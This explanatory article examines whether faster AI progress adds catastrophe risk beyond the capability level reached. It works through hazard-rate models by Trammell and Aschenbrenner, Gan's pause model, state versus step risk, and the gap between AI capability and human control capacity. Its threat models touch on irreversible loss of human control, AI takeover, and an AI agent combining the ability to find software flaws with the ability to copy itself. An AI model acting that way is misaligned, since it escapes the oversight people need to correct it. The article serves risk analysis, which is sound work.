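# Does faster AI progress add risk beyond the level of capability reached?

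## What it means for speed to matter apart from capability level

Researchers, AI companies and governments disagree about whether rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous in itself. Some hold that the danger of a powerful system depends only on its abilities, whenever it arrives. Others think the same system is more dangerous if people have had less time to prepare for it. The disagreement is hard to settle by observation because speed and capability tend to rise together. The developer that moves fastest usually also has the most capable system at any given date.

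The fixed-endpoint test is a thought experiment that separates the effect of speed from the effect of capability level. Two developers start with equally capable systems and reach the same higher level, but one takes a year and the other takes five. The test compares the total chance of a catastrophe over each period. If the totals match, speed adds no risk beyond the level reached. If the total is higher for the one-year period, speed is a danger of its own. The total could also be higher for the five-year period, because people spend longer living with systems they only half understand.

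The test must specify what else speeds up. In *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) imagines a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything. Events would happen sooner, but their outcomes would be the same. So "fast" has to mean fast relative to something that doesn't speed up, such as the months a laboratory needs to test a model or the years a parliament needs to pass a law. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) offer a historical version, in which the discoveries of the last century are compressed into a decade. The list that Forethought published with the essay includes quantum theory, the structure of DNA, jet aircraft and radar. At that rate, a government would face forty years' worth of inventions in one four-year term.

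### Speed, level, step size and acceleration

Capability level is how much a system can do at a given moment, measured by tests or tasks completed. Speed is how much that level rises per month, and acceleration is a rise in speed. Step size is how much more capable a model is than the last properly assessed model.

Progress to the same capability level can be steady or sudden. Suppose one developer's systems gain 10 points a month on some index for a year, while another's gain nothing for eleven months and then jump 120 points. Both end the year at the same level, but only the second developer's testers have to make sense of a 120-point jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay about routes to human-level AI, distinguishes jumps from fast but continuous progress, which writers often conflate. Continuous progress can also accelerate. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety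 centre, describes fast progress without jumps in which the growth rate keeps rising. A testing schedule that keeps up this year may then be too slow next year. The usual reason to expect acceleration is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models.

Faster progress can also increase the size of the step from the last assessed model to the newest one. If a developer releases a 10-point improvement every month and each assessment takes three months, every new release is 30 points above the last assessed model, even though no single improvement was large.

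The starting date is a separate matter again. Bostrom distinguishes the time until a rapid climb begins from the steepness of the climb once it has begun, and a person can want an early start and a gentle slope. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lays out the case for that combination, which its two writers attribute to OpenAI and do not fully accept themselves. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks.)

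### Three claims about speed and two replies

Some harms might come from the rate of change itself, because a technology that moves quickly enough can make equipment and institutions obsolete partway through their lifespans. An OpenAI paper on international security describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class nuclear submarines first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond what its designers could have expected at the end of its service life. If the same sensors arrived slowly, a navy would have time to retire the boats and rethink its deterrent. Bostrom expects similar turbulence if AI goes from human level to far beyond it in months or years, as groups compete for position and small ones find chances to gain outsized influence. He allows that upheaval might also make possible radical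 solutions that calmer times would rule out.

The more common claim is that faster progress leaves people less time to prepare. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out the reasoning in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 wiki page. Advancing AI may bring very rapid changes. People need time to notice problems, foresee others and choose a response, so faster change weakens their control. At some pace their involvement becomes negligible, and a future people are not steering is likely to be bad for them. The same page quotes Joe Carlsmith's 2021 argument that if highly capable systems arrive soon after the first significant warning shots (early incidents that reveal a danger), their lessons have less time to reach researchers and decision-makers.

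Grace and her co-authors also list objections to the argument. A central one is that it is unclear how much deliberate steering has ever contributed to the survival of civilisations. If it has contributed little, losing it would do little harm. They also note that the argument would support worry about many technologies, which makes it a poor guide to which ones deserve worry.

Another worry is that technologies will arrive in the wrong order. An AI system that finds flaws in software does most damage if it appears before the tools that repair them. Bostrom's principle of "differential technological development" is therefore to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Overall speed matters less here than the two claims above suggest. If attack and defence both move ten times faster, their order stays the same, and one counterargument listed by AI Impacts is that AI will probably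 speed up the detection of risks and the response to them. The order can also be wrong when progress is slow. Bostrom shows how the argument could even favour haste. Superintelligence could reduce the dangers of advanced nanotechnology, but not the reverse, so it might be better to develop superintelligence first. That holds only if waiting does not make superintelligence safer, and he thinks it probably would.

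The opposing, level-only view takes two forms. The blunter one ties risk directly to capability. According to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom and want a global ban on advanced AI. If building it is fatal on any likely schedule, taking five years instead of one changes little except the date. But Bostrom also reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, which makes sense only if enough time can make it somewhat safer. So their view is perhaps level-only over years, but not over generations.

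The subtler form ties risk to the gap between capability and safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write it as

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t),$$

where $C_{\text{AI}}$ stands for what AI systems can consequentially do at time $t$, and $C_{\text{control}}$ for the combined ability of developers, institutions and governments to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. For someone who holds that risk depends on $G$ alone, speed is a proxy, much as the age of a bridge is a proxy for its corrosion. An inspector who has measured the corrosion learns nothing more from the date on the plaque.

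This view is closer to the claim about preparation time than it looks, because on both, a faster climb can leave safeguards further behind. The fixed-endpoint test holds capability fixed but lets safeguards vary, so it counts the resulting harm as an effect of speed. A stricter test would also hold safeguards fixed at every point of the climb, and speed could then matter only if fast change is destabilising in itself. People who seem to disagree about speed may simply be using different tests. The practical dispute is over what to control. If only the gap matters, regulation should require adequate safeguards, and a speed limit is a crude substitute for measuring them. But Sienicki and Sienicki concede that nobody has a common scale for capability and safeguards, which strengthens the case for a speed limit.

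### State risk and step risk

Slower AI progress is not automatically safer, because not all risk grows with time. Bostrom distinguishes state risk from step risk. State risk is danger that builds up the longer the world stays in some condition, as it does for a soldier who keeps his head above the parapet. Step risk comes from making a transition, however long it takes. Crossing a minefield in half the time, for example, does not halve the danger. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* concludes that a step risk gives no general reason to prolong or postpone a transition.

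If all the danger in the two developers' climbs were state risk, the five-year climb would be worse, because the world would spend five years among risky intermediate systems instead of one. (The comparison changes if risk is counted up to a common date, because the fast developer then has four extra years at the top level, which may be the most dangerous.) If all the danger were step risk of a fixed size, the two climbs would be equally dangerous. Under either assumption, the faster climb to the endpoint is no more dangerous than the slower one.

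Speed can matter apart from capability level because the size of a step risk depends on what people did before taking the step. Bostrom concluded that speed matters mainly by affecting how well prepared humanity is at that moment. In 2014 he judged the background state risk low enough that a decade's delay would add very little risk. He specified that the delay should come when state risk is low, a condition that matters more as systems improve. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom suggests that systems just short of AGI could spread the means to make biological weapons or help set off a major war, which is a reason not to stay at that stage for long.

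### When changes arrive faster than responses

Preparation suffers most obviously when new capabilities turn up before anyone has dealt with the previous ones. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a timing condition:

$$\tau_{\text{AI}} < \tau_{\text{response}}.$$

Here $\tau_{\text{AI}}$ is the typical time between deployments of consequential capability changes, and the response time $\tau_{\text{response}}$ is the time needed to assess such a change and put an adequate safeguard in place.

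The inequality can hold without safeguards losing ground, as the same paper explains. Existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, the developer may delay deployment until the response is ready, or the changes may be small. Suppose capability rises by one unit a month, while each overhaul of the safeguards takes three months and adds three units of protection. The inequality holds throughout, but the gap between capability and protection returns to its starting value every third month. The gap widens over time only if capability grows faster than control, $dC_{\text{AI}}/dt > dC_{\text{control}}/dt$, with both measured on the same scale. Even a widening gap may still be within a comfortable margin, and a gap that stays constant may have been unsafe from the start.

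Whether a timing mismatch does harm depends a good deal on how many responses people can run at once. In a hypothetical example, five equal capability steps each go into use as soon as they arrive and take four months to assess. A step arrives every two months on the fast path and every six months on the slow path. A "step-month" is one month in which one step is in use without a finished assessment.

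| Total unassessed use | A step every 2 months | A step every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| All assessments run in parallel | 20 step-months | 20 step-months |
| One team assesses the steps in turn | 40 step-months | 20 step-months |

With enough teams, each of the five steps goes unassessed for four months on either path, a total of 20 step-months. With a single team, the slow path's total stays the same, because the team finishes each step two months before the next arrives. On the fast path a queue forms, and the steps go unassessed for four, six, eight, ten and twelve months, a total of 40. The queue gets longer as the run continues. Ten steps at the same pace would total 130 step-months, compared with 40 on the slow path.

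In this example, therefore, speed adds risk only when the capacity to respond is limited, and slowing down is not the only remedy. A second team would bring the fast path's total back to 20, and holding each step out of use until its assessment ends would bring both paths' totals to zero. Even when assessments run in parallel, the fast path often has two unassessed steps in use together, while the slow path never has more than one. The totals count two steps for one month the same as one step for two months, so if unassessed abilities are more dangerous in combination, the fast path is worse than its total of 20 suggests.

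### The debate since 2014

The debate uses terms from Bostrom's book, which called the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence a "takeoff" and sorted takeoffs into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes, hours or days). Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would leave time for treaties and for trial and error, but was improbable. In a fast one, everything would depend on preparations already in place. In August 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, remarked that people had argued about which speed was likely and much less about which was desirable. They preferred a slow takeoff because safety researchers would know what kind of system they faced, which could make their work several times more valuable, and because public concern might multiply the amount of work by hundreds. They advised pushing the world towards a slow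 takeoff but aiming today's safety research at fast ones, where so little work would otherwise get done that each addition counts for more. The argument over likelihood went on for years, notably between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the answer matters because, if progress were gradual, people would see a transformation under way before the situation became desperate.

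The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with 31,810 signatures, combined concerns about capability level and pace. It called for a halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Its reasoning was partly about pace, since the signatories wanted time to write shared safety protocols and endorsed an earlier OpenAI remark about agreeing to limit how fast computing power for new models grows. In a 2026 paper written from the standpoint of people now alive, Bostrom recommends, for many of its scenarios, moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because safety research should go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. The mathematician Häggström attacked the paper, along with an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, as accelerationism. Axios' *First look* (2026)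 reported that in July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for delaying superintelligence to 2040. The group does not expect anyone to prevent superintelligence altogether, but wants its development to take perhaps a decade where it might otherwise take a single year. This proposal nearly matches the fixed-endpoint test, because it would slow development without ruling out the same eventual capability.

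## Mathematical models in which risk depends on level, speed or both

The strongest formal case that speed adds no danger of its own comes from economics. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the total chance of an existential catastrophe or leaves it unchanged (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024). They define such a catastrophe as human extinction or a permanent loss of welfare on the same scale. Their model covers technology in general, with AI as one example. In a rewritten version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", though progress could still be too fast.

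### When hazard depends only on the level

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Its sum over time is the cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of a catastrophe in that time is $1 - e^{-H}$. A hazard rate of 1% a month for a year gives $H = 0.12$, or an 11% chance of catastrophe.

In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate is a function $d(A)$ of the technology level $A$ and nothing else. It is a net figure. A level at which people can engineer pathogens may also be one at which they can make vaccines quickly. If technology advances at speed $v$, crossing a small stretch $dA$ takes a time of $dA/v$. The cumulative hazard can therefore be added up level by level instead of month by month:

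$$H = \int d(A(t))\,dt = \int \frac{d(A)}{v}\,dA.$$

If the hazard rate depends only on the level of capability, faster progress lowers the cumulative hazard. The world passes through every level once at any speed, but it spends less time at each when it moves faster, so doubling the speed halves the cumulative hazard.

Suppose three successive capability levels have hazard rates of 0.2%, 1% and 0.2% a month. A developer that spends a year at each level accumulates a hazard of 0.168, a 15% chance of catastrophe. A developer moving twice as fast accumulates 0.084, or 8%. After the first year, however, the faster developer looks more reckless. It has accumulated 0.072 to the slower one's 0.024, because it has already spent six months at the most dangerous level. The slower developer hasn't reached that level yet and will spend twice as long there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly argue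 that people living through an acceleration in technology as a whole may see the danger rise and wrongly conclude that the acceleration has made long-run survival less likely.

Stopping for good is the worst choice in this model, because any hazard rate above zero eventually adds up to near-certain catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine resetting the world to 1924. The hazard rate may have been lower then, but people would face the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough resets a standoff would presumably end badly. The cumulative hazard can grow slowly after a halt, though. At 0.1% a year, it would take 400 years to reach 0.4.

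*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, includes the objection that speeding ahead makes less sense if the peak in risk is still far off or is high enough. This objection works only if people could stop short of the peak or use a delay to lower it. If the world will cross the peak anyway, a higher peak is a stronger reason to hurry.

### When richer societies buy more safety

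Nothing so far gives a reason to expect the dangerous levels to end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding policy. They write the hazard rate as

$$\lambda = \bar{\delta} A^{\alpha} x^{\beta},$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is a constant and $x$ is the fraction of possible consumption that society keeps. It gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky kinds of production or paying for things like pandemic detection. They assume that $\alpha$ is positive, so new technology raises the hazard rate if $x$ stays the same. They also assume that $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, so a society that holds its consumption steady and spends all its gains on safety can bring the hazard rate down.

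A planner then chooses $x$ to maximise people's welfare, giving less weight to later years. While people are poor, additional consumption is worth a lot and the planner gives up none of it for safety, so the hazard rate rises. Once people are rich, they have more to lose and miss the consumption less, so the planner spends heavily on safety and the hazard rate falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, a term they also use for pollution that gets worse and then better as countries grow richer. Long-run survival is possible only if the value of additional consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer (in the usual notation, if $\gamma > 1$).

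Faster growth today reduces risk because society spends less time at each dangerous level and because the prospect of a richer future makes today's planner more careful. But the benefit can be small. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard rate starts at about 0.1% a year and peaks after about 25 years, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. Any side effect that increased the remaining cumulative hazard by about 3% would cancel the gain.

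The simulation also assumes that governments respond as well as the planner would. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that bad enough policy could reverse the result, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that the actual response to existential risk is far from optimal. Much of the benefit of growth in the model comes from reaching the age of strict regulation sooner, so they do not offer the model as a case against regulation.

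### When danger comes from the change itself

All of this treats danger as state risk. In two models by the economist Charles Jones, the danger lies in developing new technology, as in a game of Russian roulette where each new invention is another pull of the trigger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover both possibilities by letting the hazard rate depend on speed as well as level. With policy left out, their formula amounts to

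$$\lambda = d(A)\,v^{b},$$

where the exponent $b$ measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to speed. Since crossing a stretch $dA$ takes a time of $dA/v$, the hazard picked up along the way is $d(A)\,v^{b}$ multiplied by $dA/v$. Over a fixed stretch of capability from $A_0$ to $A_1$, this adds up to

$$H = \int_{A_0}^{A_1} d(A)\,v^{\,b-1}\,dA.$$

Multiplying the speed by $m$ at every level therefore multiplies the cumulative hazard by $m^{b-1}$. The table applies this rule to a climb whose cumulative hazard at the original speed is 0.4, a value chosen for illustration that gives a 33% chance of catastrophe. The last column shows the result for a developer who makes the climb in one year instead of five.

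| Exponent | Cumulative hazard at double speed | Chance of catastrophe at double speed | Chance of catastrophe at five times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 0$ | 0.2 | 18% | 8% |
| $b = 1$ | 0.4 | 33% | 33% |
| $b = 2$ | 0.8 | 55% | 86% |

An exponent $b$ of 0 means pure state risk, and an exponent of 1 means pure step risk. A faster climb is more dangerous only if $b$ is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use "transition risk" for any danger that rises with speed, so the term covers more than pure step risk.

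The rule is a useful check on evidence from accidents. Suppose a developer doubles its speed and accidents per month rise by half. The developer now crosses each level in half the time, so it has fewer accidents per level than before. Accidents per month would have to more than double to show that speed adds risk over the whole climb.

Bostrom's universal accelerator is the case where $b = 1$. Each month is more dangerous, but reaching a given level of capability takes fewer months. If $b = 0$, a month at a given level is equally dangerous however much developers do in it. That assumption may fit a stockpile of weapons better than a laboratory where AI agents run more experiments every month.

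The choice of exponent is easy to miss in public debate. *AI acceleration*, an article about the 2024 paper in the newsletter Faster, please!, explains that if safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to risk. Going faster reduces the total risk if risk builds up over time, but not if it comes from the steps themselves, since the developer still takes all ten.

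Policy can change the break-even point. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once society is already giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative hazard as long as

$$b < 1 + \frac{\beta}{\gamma - 1},$$

which allows exponents above 1, because faster progress prompts more caution. But until society starts making such sacrifices the break-even exponent stays at 1, and their simulation puts the present about 25 years before that point. They also concede that their formula exaggerates the benefit by letting one sacrifice protect against any number of experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works roughly like that, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

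### The safest speed when both kinds of danger are present

Moving faster reduces state risk, but it increases transition risk if the exponent $b$ in the formula above is greater than 1. The rewritten *Existential Risk and Growth*, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, says faster growth raises transition risk under this same condition, when the hazard rate is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation". The safest speed can then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

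A short calculation shows where that speed lies. Let the hazard rate be $s + k v^{b}$, where $s$ is the state hazard and $k v^{b}$ is the part that depends on speed. Each unit of capability then adds

$$\frac{s}{v} + k v^{\,b-1}$$

to the cumulative hazard. For $b > 1$, this is smallest at

$$v^{*} = \left(\frac{s}{(b-1)\,k}\right)^{1/b}.$$

If $b = 2$, the safest speed is the one at which the two parts of the hazard rate are equal. For example, if each part contributes 0.2 to a cumulative hazard of 0.4, either doubling or halving the speed raises the total to 0.5. If the speed-driven part contributes 0.3 and the state part 0.1, halving the speed cuts the chance of catastrophe from 33% to 30%, while doubling it raises the chance to 48%. If those contributions are swapped, doubling the speed cuts the chance to 30% and halving it raises the chance to 48%. Pure step risk would add the same amount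 to the cumulative hazard at any speed, so it doesn't affect which speed is safest.

The newsletter 2PM concludes that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions", but the passage it quotes doesn't support that. If $b$ is above 1, slowing down helps anyone moving faster than $v^{*}$, and neither the newsletter nor the formula shows that AI developers are moving slower than that.

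Slowing down can increase the risk, though. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same accounting to the transition from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan takes the key figures from the AI Futures Project's judgments. At full speed, the transition lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan includes both state and step hazard, with step hazard proportional to speed, and considers a case in which no one learns anything from safety research. In that case, a rule that cut capability research from 50% to 7.7% of a laboratory's computing power would lengthen the transition to 30 months and raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the total step hazard would stay the same while the world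 spent longer at every dangerous level.

A slowdown does more harm if it restricts the laboratory to models about nine months old for its research, because most of the delay then falls late in the rise in capability, when state hazard is highest. In Gan's scenario, such a lag raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing. The effect of a slowdown therefore depends on the capability levels at which the additional months fall, even when the endpoint and the amount of learning are the same.

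### Whether the danger ends, and when protection arrives

The case for speed depends on whether the danger eventually subsides. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain in the long run. A temporary acceleration can't change that, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that it can shorten civilisation's life expectancy. In the 2019 draft that introduced the argument, Aschenbrenner allowed that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that people usually assert, with little defence, that the present is a temporary "time of perils". The policy model is partly an answer to him. It explains how the danger could end if governments respond well, but it doesn't establish that AI will follow that course.

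The top level matters even if it is only moderately dangerous. In the example with three levels, the fast developer reaches the third level after 12 months and the slow one after 24. By month 36, the fast developer has spent six fewer months at each of the first two levels and 12 more at the third. Its total hazard is lower only if the third level's hazard rate is below 0.6% a month, the average of the rates at the first two. If the hazard rate keeps rising with capability, the fast developer has the higher total.

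Protection may also improve with the calendar, whatever AI does in the meantime. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of their own in which this reverses their conclusion. The hazard rate is

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{A(t)}{(1+t)^2},$$

where the denominator stands for policies and tools that get better with time, independently of the technology that is accelerating. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 2, which leaves a 14% chance of survival. If it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the cumulative hazard is infinite and survival is impossible. Technology has outrun protection that nobody sped up to match.

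This can happen over a fixed stretch of capability too. Suppose protection lowers the hazard rate at every level by a steady proportion $c$ each month. A climb that is 1% slower spends 1% more time at each level. But it reaches the level originally due in month $t$ after a delay of 1% of $t$, during which protection lowers the hazard there by a further $ct$ percent. With pure state risk, slowing down slightly reduces the danger at levels reached after month $1/c$ and increases it at earlier ones. If protection halves the hazard every year, the dividing line is at about 17 months. With pure step risk, extra time at a level adds no risk, so any protection of this kind makes the slower climb safer.

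For AI, the protection might be legislation, better institutions or, in models with a stock of safety knowledge, research done during the delay. Some of it might be information. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a firm learns about an irreversible technology both by using more of it and by waiting. Restraint means forgoing some benefits, but it keeps the option of halting if the news is bad. *Technology Speed Limits* also describes the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments as premature in hindsight, because people learned a great deal about benefits and dangers as development continued. If protection comes from building more capable systems, it arrives sooner on the fast path, and the calendar argument is much weaker.

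Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result also concerns a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together. If AI alone speeds up and safeguards fall behind, $d(A)$ is no longer fixed.

### What could push the exponent above 1

If the exponent $b$ is above 1, ten new capabilities introduced in one month are more dangerous than the same ten introduced over ten months. One reason might be that capabilities interact. Suppose developers deploy each new capability immediately, but assessing it takes several months. Doubling the speed then about doubles the number of unassessed capabilities in use at any moment, and about quadruples the number of pairs they form. If the danger comes from pairs, such as an AI agent's ability to find software flaws combined with its ability to copy itself, the hazard rate grows with the square of speed and $b$ is about 2.

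Fixed testing schedules could have the same effect. If a developer assesses its systems every six months, doubling the speed of progress doubles the size of each step between assessments and halves the number of steps. If a step twice as large is twice as dangerous, the total risk doesn't change and $b = 1$. If it is four times as dangerous, because testers understand less about a system so far from the last one they examined, the total risk doubles and $b = 2$.

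The exponent also affects the case for a pause, since computing power can accumulate while development waits. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start of the climb lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything during it. The laboratory waits at a fairly safe level, then uses its additional computing power to move through the dangerous levels faster. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the laboratory is then waiting at a more dangerous level. These results assume that the exponent for step hazard, $b$, is 1. Gan credits the 2026 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper with the warning that if hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, the faster progress after a pause could add risk. People who worry about such a "compute overhang" are in effect worried that $b$ is above 1.

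Other factors lower the exponent. A monitoring system that covers all of a company's models needs about the same resources to protect against ten new capabilities as against one. AI might also speed up assessment as much as it speeds up development, which would keep the number of unassessed systems from growing.

A single value of $b$ probably can't describe AI development at every speed. In the earlier example of capability steps waiting for assessment, the fast path is three times as fast as the slow one. If danger is proportional to unassessed use and enough teams work in parallel, total danger is the same on both paths and $b = 1$. With one team, the fast path has twice as much unassessed use over five steps, so $b$ is about 1.6. Over ten steps it has more than three times as much, and $b$ is about 2.1. Some physical and biological systems have a sharper threshold and fail when change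 exceeds a critical rate. A developer could therefore speed up for years without adding risk, as long as its testers kept pace, and then find the next increase in speed much more dangerous than it would have expected from the earlier ones.

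## Models in which time buys safety knowledge

Slower AI progress gives researchers more time to learn how to make AI safe, but it also prolongs the period when the world is using AI that isn't safe yet. Whether slowing down is worthwhile depends on how much protection each month of research adds. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a 2026 model around that quantity.

The model follows one laboratory as its AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts. Capability, $F$, runs from 0 to 1 over this range. The laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, their shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. Total computing power doubles every six months, regardless of how the laboratory uses it.

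Capability rises at a speed of

$$\dot{F} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon},$$

where $K$ is total computing power, $x$ is the share that goes to capability research, and $\phi(F)$ is the usefulness of a model of capability $F$ as a research tool. In Gan's numerical scenario $\varepsilon$ is one half, so the laboratory needs four times the computing power to work twice as fast. The usefulness of the models rises tenfold over the climb. Progress therefore accelerates. The full-speed climb takes 18 months, and the laboratory crosses the upper half of the capability range in the last three.

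Safety research adds to a stock of safety knowledge, $S$, which lowers the hazard rate:

$$\lambda = \left[\,h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\,\right]e^{-S}.$$

Here $h(F)$ is the state hazard per month and $k(F)$ is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, so multiplying $k(F)$ by speed gives a hazard per month. Each increase of 0.69 in $S$ halves both $h(F)$ and $k(F)$. Knowledge gained on an early model also protects against later ones, so a month of research lowers the hazard from then on.

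Without the factor $e^{-S}$, slowing down could only increase risk in this model. Suppose that advancing through one range of capability adds 0.1 of state hazard and 0.1 of step hazard to the cumulative total. A laboratory that advances at half the speed doubles the state hazard but doesn't change the step hazard, so it adds 0.3 instead of 0.2. To bring this back to 0.2, it must have learned enough about safety beforehand to cut the hazard over that range by a third.

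### When a month of delay lowers risk

Suppose the laboratory pauses and then resumes the path it would otherwise have followed, at the same pace. Let $m$ be the safety knowledge it gains per month of pause, $A$ the cumulative hazard still ahead, and $w$ the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model. A one-month pause adds about $w$ of exposure. It also lowers every later hazard by a fraction of about $m$, which saves $mA$. Delay therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe if

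$$mA > w.$$

For a pause of $\delta$ months, Gan shows that the change in cumulative hazard is exactly

$$\Delta H = -\,\frac{1-e^{-m\delta}}{m}\,(mA - w).$$

The fraction is a count of effective months. It is smaller than $\delta$ because the current model becomes less dangerous as researchers learn.

The table applies the condition to Gan's full-speed path. Safety research keeps its usual 5% share during the pause and removes 8.3% of all later hazard each month ($m = 0.086$).

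| Month in which the pause starts | Hazard still ahead ($A$) | Saved per month ($mA$) | Added per month ($w$) | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

At the start, the current model is barely dangerous and all the danger from rising capability lies ahead, so a pause would lower risk even if safety research were only a fiftieth as productive as Gan assumes. From about month 16, a pause would raise risk. By month 17, safety research would have to be more than three times as productive as Gan assumes to justify a pause. These results depend heavily on Gan's assumption that three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the upper half of the capability range. If today's models were already very dangerous, an early pause would reduce risk by less.

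### Learning first, then repeating the climb

Gan uses the model to ask whether a regulator could guarantee both that the hazard rate stays under a ceiling and that no capability arrives more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit represents the time a foreign rival would need to catch up, which is about a year. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies.

With no safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so it would have to be halved about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. A laboratory that puts everything into safety research would have 20 times the usual computing power for it, but would learn only 2.74 times as fast. Half of ordinary learning comes from things like studying models already in use, which needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns to computing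 power. At 2.74 times the ordinary rate, each halving takes 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling takes about 17 months.

The laboratory has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even spending all 30 months on it would not be enough, so the laboratory could not keep both promises under any policy.

A laboratory also has to develop the final model in that time. Gan's solution is "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the laboratory makes no capability progress and puts all its computing power, which quadruples over the year, into safety research. It can then repeat the original capability path exactly a year late with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, and use the other 87.5% for safety.

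Once the laboratory resumes, its capabilities advance as fast as they would have without the policy. Risk falls because of preparation before the advance and more safety research during it, so two advances at the same speed to the same capability level can carry very different risks. In this model, calendar time matters because people can use it to learn, and slower progress is only one way to get more of it.

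Learn-then-replay keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At the assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 2% with learn-then-replay and 75% at full speed. At 69% of that productivity, the chance is 8% with learn-then-replay, and at full speed it would be about 88% if the models were just as dangerous. Gan compares the 8% with the 75%, although the two figures assume different levels of productivity.

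Under this plan, customers receive nothing for 30 months, so they lose all of the first two years' service and 13% of the value of five years' service. The five-year loss looks small because computing power grows so quickly that most of the value comes in the later years. A regulator confident that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes could choose a version with 7.5 months of learning and some service to customers during the climb. This would reduce the loss to 4.1% of five-year value and about half of the first two years' value, and leave an 8% risk.

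### Where the scenario's numbers come from

Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan infers the figure from judgements by the AI Futures Project, which put the risk of the full-speed climb at 75% and thought that a system of outside risk assessment could cut it to about 40%. Gan assumes that such a system is equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, with no growth in computing power, and solves for the research productivity at which this pause lowers the risk to 40%. The formula above then gives 7.5 effective months, each removing 0.117 of hazard, which lowers cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.51.

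Gan assumed from the start that a year of delay would greatly reduce the danger, so the scenario can't be evidence for that claim. Readers who already accept it can use the scenario to work out what else follows, such as when to pause and what to do with the time.

The 75% is also high compared with other estimates. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. The productivity thresholds stay at 57% and 69% if the full-speed risk is 25%, 10% or 5%, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. At 25%, the ceiling is 0.0102 a month.

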